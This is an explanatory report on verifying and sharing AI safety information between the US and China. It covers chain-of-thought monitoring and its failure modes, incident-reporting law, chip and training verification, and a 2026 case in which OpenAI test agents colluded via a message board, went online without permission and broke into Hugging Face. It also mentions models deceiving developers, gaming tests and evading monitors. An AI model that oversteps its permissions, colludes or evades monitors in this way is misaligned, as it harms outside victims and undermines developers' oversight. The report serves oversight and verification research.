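Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer or act, and a second model can monitor it. Suppose an agent that sorts invoices can't open a file and writes that it will try a manager's password. The monitor could stop the agent before it logs in. An ordinary log would show only that somebody had logged in as the manager.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued that reading a model's written reasoning gives developers an unusual chance to detect its intent to misbehave. They accepted that this method would miss some cases and wanted companies to use it alongside others. They also thought developers could easily lose this chance, for example by rewarding reasoning that looks good or by adopting designs that reason in numbers instead of words. The 41 researchers included staff of competing companies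 (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta), but nobody from a Chinese institution.

The method works best if the reasoning is faithful, meaning it reflects what led to the answer. If a model gives an answer because the user hinted at it, then writes out a calculation that appears to justify it, a reader will be misled about why the model gave that answer.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes three ways monitoring can fail. A model's written reasoning may leave out what the monitor needs, it may be too hard to read, or the monitor may misjudge clear reasoning. The first is the most serious because a better monitor can't recover missing information. Recent models can also do more without writing their reasoning down, which makes the method's future doubtful.

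The paper's main result, which is more hopeful, is that training a model specifically to write informative reasoning made it easier to monitor. The researchers linked this to greater faithfulness, but they don't yet know whether the gains would survive further training or a model's attempts to evade the monitor. This kind of training is also in some tension with the earlier warning about rewarding reasoning, because a model could learn to write whatever satisfies the monitor.

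According to *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), a developer would have to find out what dangerous things a model can do without written reasoning before basing a safety case on this method. American and Chinese teams could develop tests for this in parallel on open-weight models and compare which training methods make reasoning less readable. They would be much less willing to exchange their models' reasoning, because a competitor could use it to train a model to imitate theirs.

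### What companies already have to report

China, the European Union and California all require some reporting, but for different events.

China's 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to stop illegal content when they find it and inform the authorities. Illegal content can include political speech, so a Chinese total of incidents would include cases that an American regulator wouldn't recognise as incidents. Separate Chinese rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, set much shorter reporting deadlines than the European or Californian rules.

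The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible remedies (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Act defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to (DLA Piper, 2025). A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds fixed reporting deadlines. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

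California's law, the California Legislature's *SB 53*, took effect in January 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists three kinds of reportable incident, all involving actual harm. *SB 53* also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls. CalMatters (2025) gives the reporting deadlines and a maximum fine of $1 million per violation. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, large developers must also send summaries to the state, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

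| | China | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to report | Illegal content; serious cybersecurity incidents | Deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights | Deaths or injuries from tampering, theft or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception by models |
| Deadline | For cybersecurity, four hours, or one hour for critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or injury is imminent |
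| Models used only inside a company | The generative AI measures cover only services offered to the public | Disputed | Regular summaries of catastrophic risk |

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards for the test. About 1,200 agents had been communicating through an improvised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack, according to an outside review described in SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*.

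*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the sequence from a talk OpenAI gave in August. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) identifies earlier warnings in the company's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and going online without permission | That team |
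| 27 June | A security tool raised an alarm, but on-call staff let the test continue | OpenAI's security staff |
| 4 July | The agents' activity caused an outage; OpenAI deleted their messages and reported a software flaw to the supplier | OpenAI, and the supplier as to the flaw |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it | The public, but not whose system it was |
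| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigated a break-in on its own network, contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials and realised that its agents were responsible | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed the incident | The public |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack that an AI system ran from start to finish. For several days, the victim knew that AI agents had attacked it but not who had sent them. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, Beijing could easily have suspected the American government.

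Beijing would first have needed to know that a private company's test had gone wrong and that no government had ordered an attack. It would also have needed to know which systems the agents had reached, which credentials to cancel, whether any agents were still active, and whom to call. It would not have needed details of the agents' techniques, which would be useful to other attackers.

Sharing the earlier warnings would have been more valuable here than an emergency line between governments, which would have saved very little time. OpenAI didn't realise what its agents had done until 20 July, and told the public the next day. A report in late May that agents were getting online without permission would have come about seven weeks before Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI concluded that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner. An early report might also be easier to believe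 than an explanation offered after the victim has discovered the attack.

Private early notice has some precedent. Foo (2026) reported that OpenAI told the European Commission about its incident before it told the public, and that Anthropic did the same after its models broke into three organisations' systems during tests.

It is less clear whether the law required this. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) names two models in the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful one that OpenAI hadn't released. The unreleased model did most of the damage, but the European reporting duty begins when a company puts a model on the market. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four readings of the Act that would cover internal use, but finds the exception for scientific research especially complicated. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic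 replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic by December, though legal experts had questioned whether the Act reaches that far.

OpenAI says that the safeguards on its commercial products would have recognised the attack as unsafe. The company seems to have monitored its customers' agents more closely than its own. An international scheme that covered only released models would therefore have missed where monitoring was weakest.

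### What a shared definition would need

A definition based only on harm leaves out many events another country would want to know about. Nobody has shown that the agents on the German wiki did any measurable damage. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI eventually filed a European report about the wiki incident, but not about another incident, known as RubyGems. It adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI itself has complained that the industry has no established standard for disclosing such behaviour.

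The definition also shouldn't depend on knowing the cause. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first saw the break-in as a security problem and only later as a case of misaligned models. Under the European code, a company would have five days to report an incident it classed as a cybersecurity breach, but 15 days if it classed the incident as serious harm. A rule based on what the agent did would avoid some of this confusion.

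A severity scale could work the same way. Here is an illustration:

| Level | What the AI system did | Who should hear |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Broke its rules inside the developer's own systems | The national authority, in yearly totals |
| 2 | Reached the internet or an outside system without permission, with no known damage | The national authority, within days |
| 3 | Broke into somebody else's system | The victim and its government, within a day |
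| 4 | Caused deaths or disrupted critical infrastructure | Every affected government, at once |

On this scale, OpenAI's agents reached level 2 in late May and level 3 in July. The levels depend on facts that a company can often establish early, and the company can raise the level as it learns more. But level 2 could lead to a very large number of reports. If hundreds of agents made the same unauthorised connection in one test, the rules would have to define whether that was one incident or hundreds.

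Countries wouldn't need identical laws. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that California can accept compliance with a suitable federal reporting standard in place of its own. Two countries could similarly recognise each other's reporting forms. The European Commission (2025) has already tried to align its reporting of incidents involving high-risk AI systems with a framework from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. China isn't a member, so it may want to help write the reporting categories before adopting them.

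### Why experts agree, and what companies fear

Incident reporting is one of the easiest subjects for experts to agree on, partly because all three jurisdictions already do some of it and partly because, as RAND argued, it reveals less than technical work does. It can also start without much trust. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), Sun Chenghao made this point about an American proposal for a notification system and suggested agreeing on contact points, classes of incident and emergency procedures. The agreement may be weaker than it looks, because experts who all support "sharing incidents" can still disagree about whether a harmless escape counts as one.

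Companies have good reasons to be wary of reporting incidents, since a report can reveal a weakness before anyone has repaired it or show what a company is working on. OpenAI's disclosure, for example, revealed that it had an unreleased model capable of breaking into real companies. The two sides could reduce the risk of exposing a weakness by telling the software's supplier first and leaving technical details out of the international report. It is harder to avoid revealing a company's work, because leaving out how capable the model was may also obscure how serious the incident was.

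Legal risk also deters companies from reporting incidents. The European Commission says that reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, and California exempts reports from its public-records law and publishes only anonymised totals. But Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about a month after its disclosure. A company that expects the same treatment may report as little as the law allows, and foreign governments would then receive even less.

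Countries should almost never share users' conversations with AI systems. If criminals use a model to plan a cyberattack, the other country needs to know the method, the likely targets and how to recognise the attack, and it can usually learn this without reading anyone's chats. Sharing a list of suspended accounts would be more dangerous. A Chinese list of "harmful" users might include dissidents, and an American company that acted on it could help the Chinese government find or silence them.

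## How can one side check the other's claims about a model?

Incident reports and test results help a rival only if it can believe them. A company in either country might tell the other's government that a deployed model passed a particular test with particular safeguards on. That claim could be false because the company tested a different model, altered the test or misreported the score. It could also be true at first but stop being true if the company later changed the model or switched off a filter.

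For an open-weight model, officials can check most of this by downloading the model and rerunning the test. They can't do that for a closed model, and a company may also host a different version of an open one. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways for a company to save money without users noticing, such as compressing the model, skipping some of its layers or sending requests to a smaller model at busy times.

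### Fixing the model and the test in advance

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short string calculated from a file. Changing a single parameter of a model changes its fingerprint completely, and nobody has a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. Before the test, the company publishes the model's fingerprint, and the tester publishes one for the questions and marking code. The fingerprints don't reveal the files, but both sides can use them later to check that nobody swapped a file.

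The company can also let others check part of a file. It splits the weights into blocks, hashes each block, then hashes the results in pairs until one fingerprint remains. With 1,024 blocks, it can prove that a block belongs to the model by revealing that block and ten hashes.

Comparing fingerprints works for a model of any size, but it shows only that two files are identical. Every update changes the fingerprint, so the two sides would need a rule about which updates require a new test. Compression also changes it. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) suggest letting a trusted machine compress the model and sign a statement linking the two fingerprints. The statement proves which model the compressed version came from, but the two may behave differently. In their experiments, a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test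 and the uncompressed model scored 58.9%, though the two runs also differed in other settings.

### A sealed room for a secret test and a secret model

A fingerprint can't show that the company used the right model during the test. To confirm that, the tester has to observe the test or trust something that monitors it. Bengio and colleagues describe the ideal arrangement as double-blind, meaning the evaluator can't see the model's parameters and the developer can't see which tests the evaluator runs. They say such facilities are known to be possible, but that what has been built so far falls short.

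The room could be a guarded building with offline computers, or it could be a protected area inside a processor, called an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype of the second kind, which works as follows:

1. The enclave starts up with software that both sides have inspected, and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a certificate, called an attestation, that identifies the software.
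2. The developer and the tester check the chipmaker's signature and compare the certificate with the software they agreed on.
3. The developer encrypts the model for the enclave and sends it in. The tester does the same with the test. The machine's owner can read neither.
4. The enclave runs the test and calculates a single overall score.
5. It signs a statement that ties the score to the fingerprints of the model and the test, and posts the statement to a public log.

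The company can later serve the model from another enclave, which starts only if the model's fingerprint matches the log. Each reply then comes with a signed statement linking it to the audited model and its score.

Releasing only one score also protects the model from a dishonest tester, who might write a test to extract the weights. A score from 0 to 100 carries less than seven bits of information, while the compressed Llama model takes up about 32 billion bits. A long report of the model's answers could reveal much more than a score. Enclaves therefore suit fixed questions with automatic marking, but are awkward for testers who need to read each answer before deciding what to try next.

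The prototype was slow because its enclaves ran on ordinary processors. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on a graphics chip (GPU). Schnabl and colleagues expected GPUs with built-in protection to reduce this to as little as five times.

Such GPUs are now in commercial use. Phala, which runs models only on attested hardware, handled 40 to 75 billion tokens a day for one marketplace until November 2026, according to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026). The speed problem therefore looks solvable, but the trust problem is harder.

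### Who made the chip?

Song points out that trusting an attestation means trusting the chipmaker's secret keys and basic software, and the signing chip's resistance to attack. Intel, AMD, Nvidia and Amazon, which supply the main systems, are all American. A Chinese official could reasonably ask whether the US government might get one of them to sign a false attestation, and Americans would ask the same about a Chinese chip. The machine's owner can also open it up and tamper with it. Researchers have found several attacks on enclaves, including some that manipulate the computer's memory.

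Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on chips from several makers, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. This makes a false result harder to pass off but increases the risk that the model or the test will leak. If an American and a Chinese chip each had an independent 10% chance of a hidden flaw, there would be only a 1% chance that both were flawed, but a 19% chance that at least one was, which could be enough for a leak.

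Sound hardware can still run unsafe software. When an attacker breached Phala in November 2026, the server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At another provider, NEAR AI, an attacker exploited flaws in the software inside the protected machine. The hardware there worked properly, but it only identifies the software and doesn't check it for mistakes. An enclave for US-China tests would probably have more careful reviewers than a start-up's product, but it would also attract much more capable attackers.

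### Checking a calculation without seeing it

A **zero-knowledge proof** lets one side prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret inputs. The other side doesn't have to trust the prover's hardware, which makes this method especially attractive for rivals.

Most of the work in running a language model consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices, and there is a quick way to check such a multiplication. Say a company multiplies matrix *A*, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by matrix *B*, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). It claims that the answer is *C*, with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The checker picks two random numbers, say *r* = (1, 2), and compares

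*A × (B × r)* with *C × r*

*B × r* is (17, 23), and *A* times that is (63, 143). *C × r* is also (63, 143), so the claim passes. If the company had written 51 instead of 50, the second number in *C × r* would have been 145 and the checker would have caught the error.

A wrong answer passes the check only if the random numbers cancel out the error, which is extremely unlikely when the numbers come from a large enough range. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the check takes about 50 million small multiplications, while repeating the calculation in the usual way takes about 69 billion.

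The company has to commit to its answer before it learns the random numbers. Otherwise it could construct a wrong answer that passes the check. Full proof systems use related checks for every step of the model's computation. They usually derive the random numbers from a hash of the company's commitments, so that the company can't choose them. Zero-knowledge systems also mask the values so that the checker learns nothing about the weights.

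### How fast the proofs have improved

The idea of using zero-knowledge proofs for safety tests dates back to at least 2024. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* (2024) proposed proving a private model's scores and then checking that the company was serving the same model, but demonstrated this only on small models. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, February 2026) still described zero-knowledge proofs as infeasible for large models.

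In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a system in which a provider commits to a model and then proves that that model produced each response. The developers tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. According to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), one Nvidia H100 chip can prove about 110 tokens a second. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and anyone can check it on an ordinary processor in about 17 seconds.

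Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that only one earlier system had managed such a proof for Llama 4 Maverick, and that it took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve would need about nine seconds.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a second system, whose proofs cover a complete reply, including how the model chose each word and when it stopped. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, a proof covering 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds on one GPU and cost 6.4 cents. The proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and someone who collected about 19,000 of them could work out the model's weights, so Solberg recommends the system for open-weight models.

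Other methods need less computation but check less or reveal more. Song's system, FlashProve-Next, checks a random sample of the calculations behind a response. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), proving a reply took milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for an older zero-knowledge system, zkLLM, on Llama 2 7B. But each quick proof exposes some of the model's weights.

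| Method | Largest model shown | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestable Audits | 8 billion parameters, compressed | About 48 times ordinary GPU use | Both sides must trust the chipmaker |
| Sable | 32 billion | 41 to 50 times the time needed to run the model | Proofs gradually reveal the weights |
| FlashProve | 400 billion | 72 to 94 times ordinary GPU use | Checks one token per proof by default |
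| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion, with partial trials on larger models | 450 seconds of GPU time for one proof | Tolerates cheating below a set limit |
| Lightweight proofs | 7 billion | Milliseconds | Each proof reveals some weights |

These costs are manageable for a test. If a model gave 300 answers of 4,096 tokens each, Sable could prove all of them in under eight hours on one GPU, for about $19. But proving every reply of a popular service would multiply the company's computing needs by 40 or more.

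Proofs are at an earlier stage for AI agents, which take many steps and use outside tools. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) proved a complete run of a coding assistant in about 100 seconds. A hacking test can involve a far longer run.

### What these proofs leave out

FlashProve and Sable both prove calculations done in whole numbers, but companies normally run models with decimals, which the chip rounds during the calculation. The rounding depends on the chip and on the order in which it adds the numbers, so the same model can give slightly different results on different machines. Solberg's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. On a general knowledge test, the whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored about 1.5 percentage points lower than the originals. For the proof to cover the model that customers use,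 a company would have to serve them the whole-number version.

Solberg also points out that FlashProve doesn't check how a model samples its words, and that if a company cuts a reply short, the proof still passes for the shorter reply. In a safety test, the company could cut off an answer just before the dangerous part. Solberg is comparing FlashProve with his own system, but Anthropic doesn't claim its work is finished either, and calls it "intermediate progress".

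Song's method avoids the whole-number problem by accepting small rounding differences in the normal version of the model. If a share *σ* of the calculations is wrong and the proof checks *k* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

*1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ*

If half the calculations were wrong, 20 checks would miss all the errors only about once in a million times. Song uses 315 checks by default because a company could keep generating proofs in private until one happened to pass, and more checks make that harder.

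Even then, the guarantee covers only cheating above the limit. At the default setting, a company could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering the limit to 10% takes 2,073 checks and makes each proof about 6.6 times as much work. The default is probably good enough to catch a company that uses a cheaper model, but it is much less suited to safety, where changing one sentence can turn a refusal into instructions.

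### Are the safeguards still on?

A model can pass a test with its safeguards on and go into service without them. The evidence needed to rule this out depends on the safeguard:

| Safeguard | What would show that it is on |
|---|---|
| Refusal training | Proof that the tested weights produced the reply |
| Hidden instructions to the model | The same proof, if the company's commitment includes the instructions |
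| Filters on inputs and outputs | A fingerprint for each filter, and proof that every reply passed through it |
| Account limits and human review | Records, interviews and trial accounts |

Refusal training is the easiest guardrail to check because it is part of the weights. FlashProve-Next also commits the company to its hidden instructions, but Song excludes outside classifiers, which would need their own commitment. A service could therefore switch off all its classifiers and still give a perfect proof that the tested model wrote a reply. The classifiers are usually much smaller than the model, so proving that they ran should add little computation.

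A company could publish a fingerprint of each day's replies. Inspectors would then choose some at random, and the company would only have to prove that those came from the approved model. If 1% of the replies came from an unapproved model, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. If proving a reply takes 50 times as much computing power as producing it, proving 300 would take as much as producing 15,000 extra replies, or 1.5% of the total for a service that sends a million a day. Inspectors could also send the prompts themselves from ordinary-looking accounts, which would avoid exposing users' conversations.

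This works only for replies the company declares. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of an internal test with some safeguards disabled, so a random check of OpenAI's public service would have found nothing wrong. Lui (2026) notes in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* that checks on whether computers run only permitted models also need ways to account for undeclared computing.

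A trusted **third-party auditor** can check things that cryptography can't. The auditor could be an institute in a country on good terms with both sides, perhaps Singapore. It could receive the model from one government and the test from the other, run the test and report only the result. Its staff could also ask who has the authority to turn off a filter and review what happened the last time someone turned one off. Bengio and colleagues think independent testers can help validate developers' claims, but they say audits of how AI organisations manage safety are still uncommon.

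An auditor with access to both sides' secrets would be a very attractive target for spies. One way to address this is to combine the methods, so that the auditor could inspect an enclave's building, staff and setup while the enclave keeps the model and the test secret from the auditor as well.

### Backdoors in the checking tools

The two sides would probably want to develop these tools together, because neither would trust a tool that the other had made alone. In the Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on methods for verifying nuclear tests. Bucknall and colleagues say that this helped arms control agreements to progress. A jointly built tool could still contain a hidden backdoor, so they recommend open development and rewards for outsiders who find flaws.

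Miller's survey of attested services suggests that openness alone isn't enough. Months before the attack on NEAR AI, outside reviewers had noticed that some controls lacked a password, but they missed the other flaws the attacker needed. Four volunteer reviews, one of them Miller's, missed a different weakness in another company's encryption. These were apparently ordinary mistakes, and a government would presumably take more care to hide a backdoor. Miller found only one professional audit of the software and no programme that paid people to report flaws in these services.

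Proofs have an advantage because each country can write its own program to check them. FlashProve comes with two such programs, a fast one for daily use and a slow one with mathematically proved guarantees, and both gave the same result on every test proof. China could write a third from the published specification and run it on Chinese computers. A backdoor in the American checker then wouldn't help an American company fool Beijing. The specification could still contain a mistake, and Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that its paper, its formal proofs and its working code all match.

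### Claims that no proof can settle

Verification shows that a result is genuine, but not that people are interpreting it correctly. If a model behaves well because it recognises a safety test, a zero-knowledge proof will correctly confirm that it passed, even though the model may behave differently outside the test.

In principle, a company could prove the output of an interpretability probe without revealing the model's activations, because a probe is a small formula applied to them. The other side could then be sure that the probe's "deception score" was low, but not that the probe detects deception. Such proofs won't help it check a model's aims until someone has a reliable test for those aims.

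Claims about training fall in between. A company's claim that it removed dangerous biology from its training data is precise, but it concerns a huge calculation that happened months ago. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes zero-knowledge proofs of training for models of up to 13 billion parameters. For the largest, the proof took about 131 seconds for a sample of 512 tokens, while leading models train on trillions of tokens. For now, testing whether the model knows the biology is probably more useful.

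### Which kinds of cooperation need checks?

| Area | Needs almost no checking | Needs checking |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Published methods, findings about open-weight models | Findings about closed models |
| Guardrails | Filter code, hazard categories, lessons from failures | Claims that safeguards are on for every user |
| Evaluations | Test methods, thresholds, results for open-weight models | Scores for closed or unreleased models |
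| Monitoring | Definitions, reporting forms, emergency contacts | Incident totals, claims that nothing happened |

Much of what the experts propose to share falls in the middle column. If a Chinese team publishes a sparse autoencoder for Qwen, an American team can download it and test whether it works. The two countries could begin by sharing work of this kind, without waiting for any of these methods to mature.

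Guardrails on closed models need the most checking because a company can change them at any time. A test score for a fixed model needs checking only once, and the technology for doing this is the most advanced.

Cryptography helps least with monitoring. A cryptographic fingerprint can prove that nobody altered a log after a certain date, but not that the company recorded everything. The victim of an incident can often confirm it, as Hugging Face could, but if a company reports no incidents, there may be nobody else who can confirm that.

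## How can one side know that nothing is being hidden?

A company can prove that its public model passed a test and still have a second model that it never mentioned. This matters little if two countries only swap test methods or data filters, but it matters a great deal for red lines, because the scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 wanted no AI system anywhere to have certain abilities. A country can't confirm that by examining only the systems its rival chooses to show.

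Most proposals for verifying AI agreements start with computing power, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips for months, and the chips need buildings, electricity and cooling. Searching for the model itself is impractical, since its weights fit on a few disks. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, argue that tracking chips is less intrusive than tracking electricity, which has too many other uses, or data and algorithms, which take up too little space.

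They identify four ways a developer could cheat: lie about what its chips did, openly declare a model that breaks the rules and hope nobody notices, run secret work in a data centre that inspectors know about, or build a hidden one. A careful cheat would choose the method least likely to be detected, so a scheme that catches 99% of the first three kinds of cheating and 20% of hidden data centres has roughly a 20% chance of catching a violation.

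### Counting the chips

Under a chip register, owners report how many AI chips they have and where, and inspectors count a random sample on site. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that tracking chips from the factory is more reliable than searching for secret data centres. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, add that only three firms make the fast memory used with these chips, and that a single company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest circuits.

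Chips that already exist are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which 15.7 million have a known corporate owner. They expect that further work could trace many of the rest but would leave about a million unaccounted for. That figure is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, and it is still high enough to be a concern.

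Chips could also help prove where they are. A server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres. This is precise enough to distinguish Virginia from Beijing, but not to find a building. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could have another machine reply in the chip's place.

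Inspectors could install cameras in declared data centres and check what goes in and out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors also can't learn what chips are computing by counting them.

### Watching what known chips do

Chips have to exchange far more data during training than when answering questions in text. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest dividing a data centre into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and slow links to everything outside. The chips could still run a chatbot but couldn't efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would only have to check the network equipment and keep cameras on it, without seeing any code. But the slow links might also prevent legitimate work with images or video.

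*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that devices on a cluster's network links record a cryptographic fingerprint and timestamp for all data that enters or leaves. If inspectors later ask about a particular day, the operator would have to show that its declared work matches the fingerprints. Devices on the links between individual chips would reveal more, but Baker and colleagues say that the strongest versions would require new hardware next to the chips.

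Power sensors can help to account for the chips' time. Suppose that 10,000 chips run for 90 days, which is 21.6 million chip-hours, and that the declared work should have taken only 18 million. Inspectors would ask what happened in the other 3.6 million. But if their estimate has a 10% margin of error, they could miss about 2.2 million chip-hours, as much as 1,000 chips can do in the same period. (These numbers are invented.)

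These devices are all outside the AI chip. Security features inside the chip could report its activity more directly, but they have the weaknesses described for enclaves, and a hardware flaw may be impossible to fix without replacing the chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### Re-running part of the training

A developer can log a training run by saving the model's weights at regular intervals, along with the data and code used between saves. Inspectors can then pick segments of the run at random, repeat the training from the saved weights, and check whether they get roughly the next saved weights.

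If a share *f* of the segments is false and inspectors re-run *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one is

*1 − (1 − f)ᵏ*

For *f* = 1% and *k* = 300, this is about 95%, the same as for random checks of a service's replies. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the length of the run, so in a run of 100,000 segments, inspectors would repeat only 0.3% of the work.

The formula holds only if the developer must commit to the whole log before learning which segments inspectors will choose, and if a false segment always fails the check. The second condition is doubtful. Honest re-runs can differ slightly because of rounding, so inspectors have to accept small differences, and a developer might be able to construct a convincing record of training that never happened. If only one in five false segments failed, 300 checks would catch the cheating about 45% of the time, and inspectors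 would need about 1,500 checks to get back to 95%.

A small violation is also easy to miss. If a developer falsified one segment in 100,000, perhaps to hide some training on weapons data, 300 checks would find it only 0.3% of the time. Inspectors also can't re-run training that is missing from the log, so they need to account for how the chips' time was used.

Re-running requires the developer's code, data and weights. Scher and Thiergart think that in some futures these could be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a neutral data centre that both countries would build and guard, where automatic checks could use the secret files without either government seeing the other's. Baker and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in which inspectors would supply and run the computers, while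 the side being inspected would control what information left the building.

### Looking for data centres that nobody declared

Satellites can find large data centres fairly well. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment looks out of place on a fairly small building. Koopmanschap and Barten report that one program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container.

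Electricity records have a similar weakness. Data centres draw power steadily day and night, but so do smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines. The United States alone has at least 137 large crypto-mining sites.

Those estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a government that tried might conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 chips. It could put them underwater, but according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), it is unclear whether that would work at the scale needed to train leading models. Few companies have built data centres underwater, so Baker and colleagues think a government might prefer to build underground or disguise the site as another kind of facility.

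Insiders may reveal a project that satellites can't detect. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If 200 people know about a secret project and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87%. With 20 people, it falls to 18%. A government that involved only a few carefully vetted staff would therefore be much less likely to be exposed, and small teams will become more practical as AI systems do more of the engineering.

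Governments could offer whistleblowers rewards and anonymity. Baker and colleagues also suggest regular in-person meetings between staff and inspectors, which would make it harder for a state to silence someone. Intelligence agencies can look for hidden projects without the other country's consent, though they may not want to reveal how they found one.

### Why arms control is rare

States often reject arms control because they fear secret cheating. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this explanation is incomplete, since a state could let inspectors look everywhere. But those inspectors would also learn how to attack the sites they inspect. A deal needs enough openness to deter cheating without endangering the state that opens up, and sometimes no level of openness does both.

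Their model shows how much detection a deal needs. In simplified form, a state will keep to a deal if

*[s + d × (1 − s)] × V ≥ s × G − c*

Here *s* is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and *d* is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. *V* is the value the deal creates by avoiding an arms race or war, *G* is what the state would gain by arming, compared with having no deal, and *c* is the cost of an attempt.

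Suppose that *s* is 10%, *V* is 10, *G* is 50 and *c* is 1. The right-hand side is then 4. If *d* is 20%, the left-hand side is 2.8, so the state gains by cheating. If inspections raise *d* to 40%, the left-hand side is 4.6 and the deal can hold. But if those inspections also expose the state's defences, it may refuse them.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. The office that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. Inspecting that office would have helped the Americans reach him. He obstructed inspectors even though he had no active weapons programme to hide, and officials in Washington took this as evidence that he had one.

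Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could easily see under construction. They couldn't agree to limit aircraft, because factories that built civilian planes could switch to bombers, and Britain feared that inspections would reveal how poorly armed it was.

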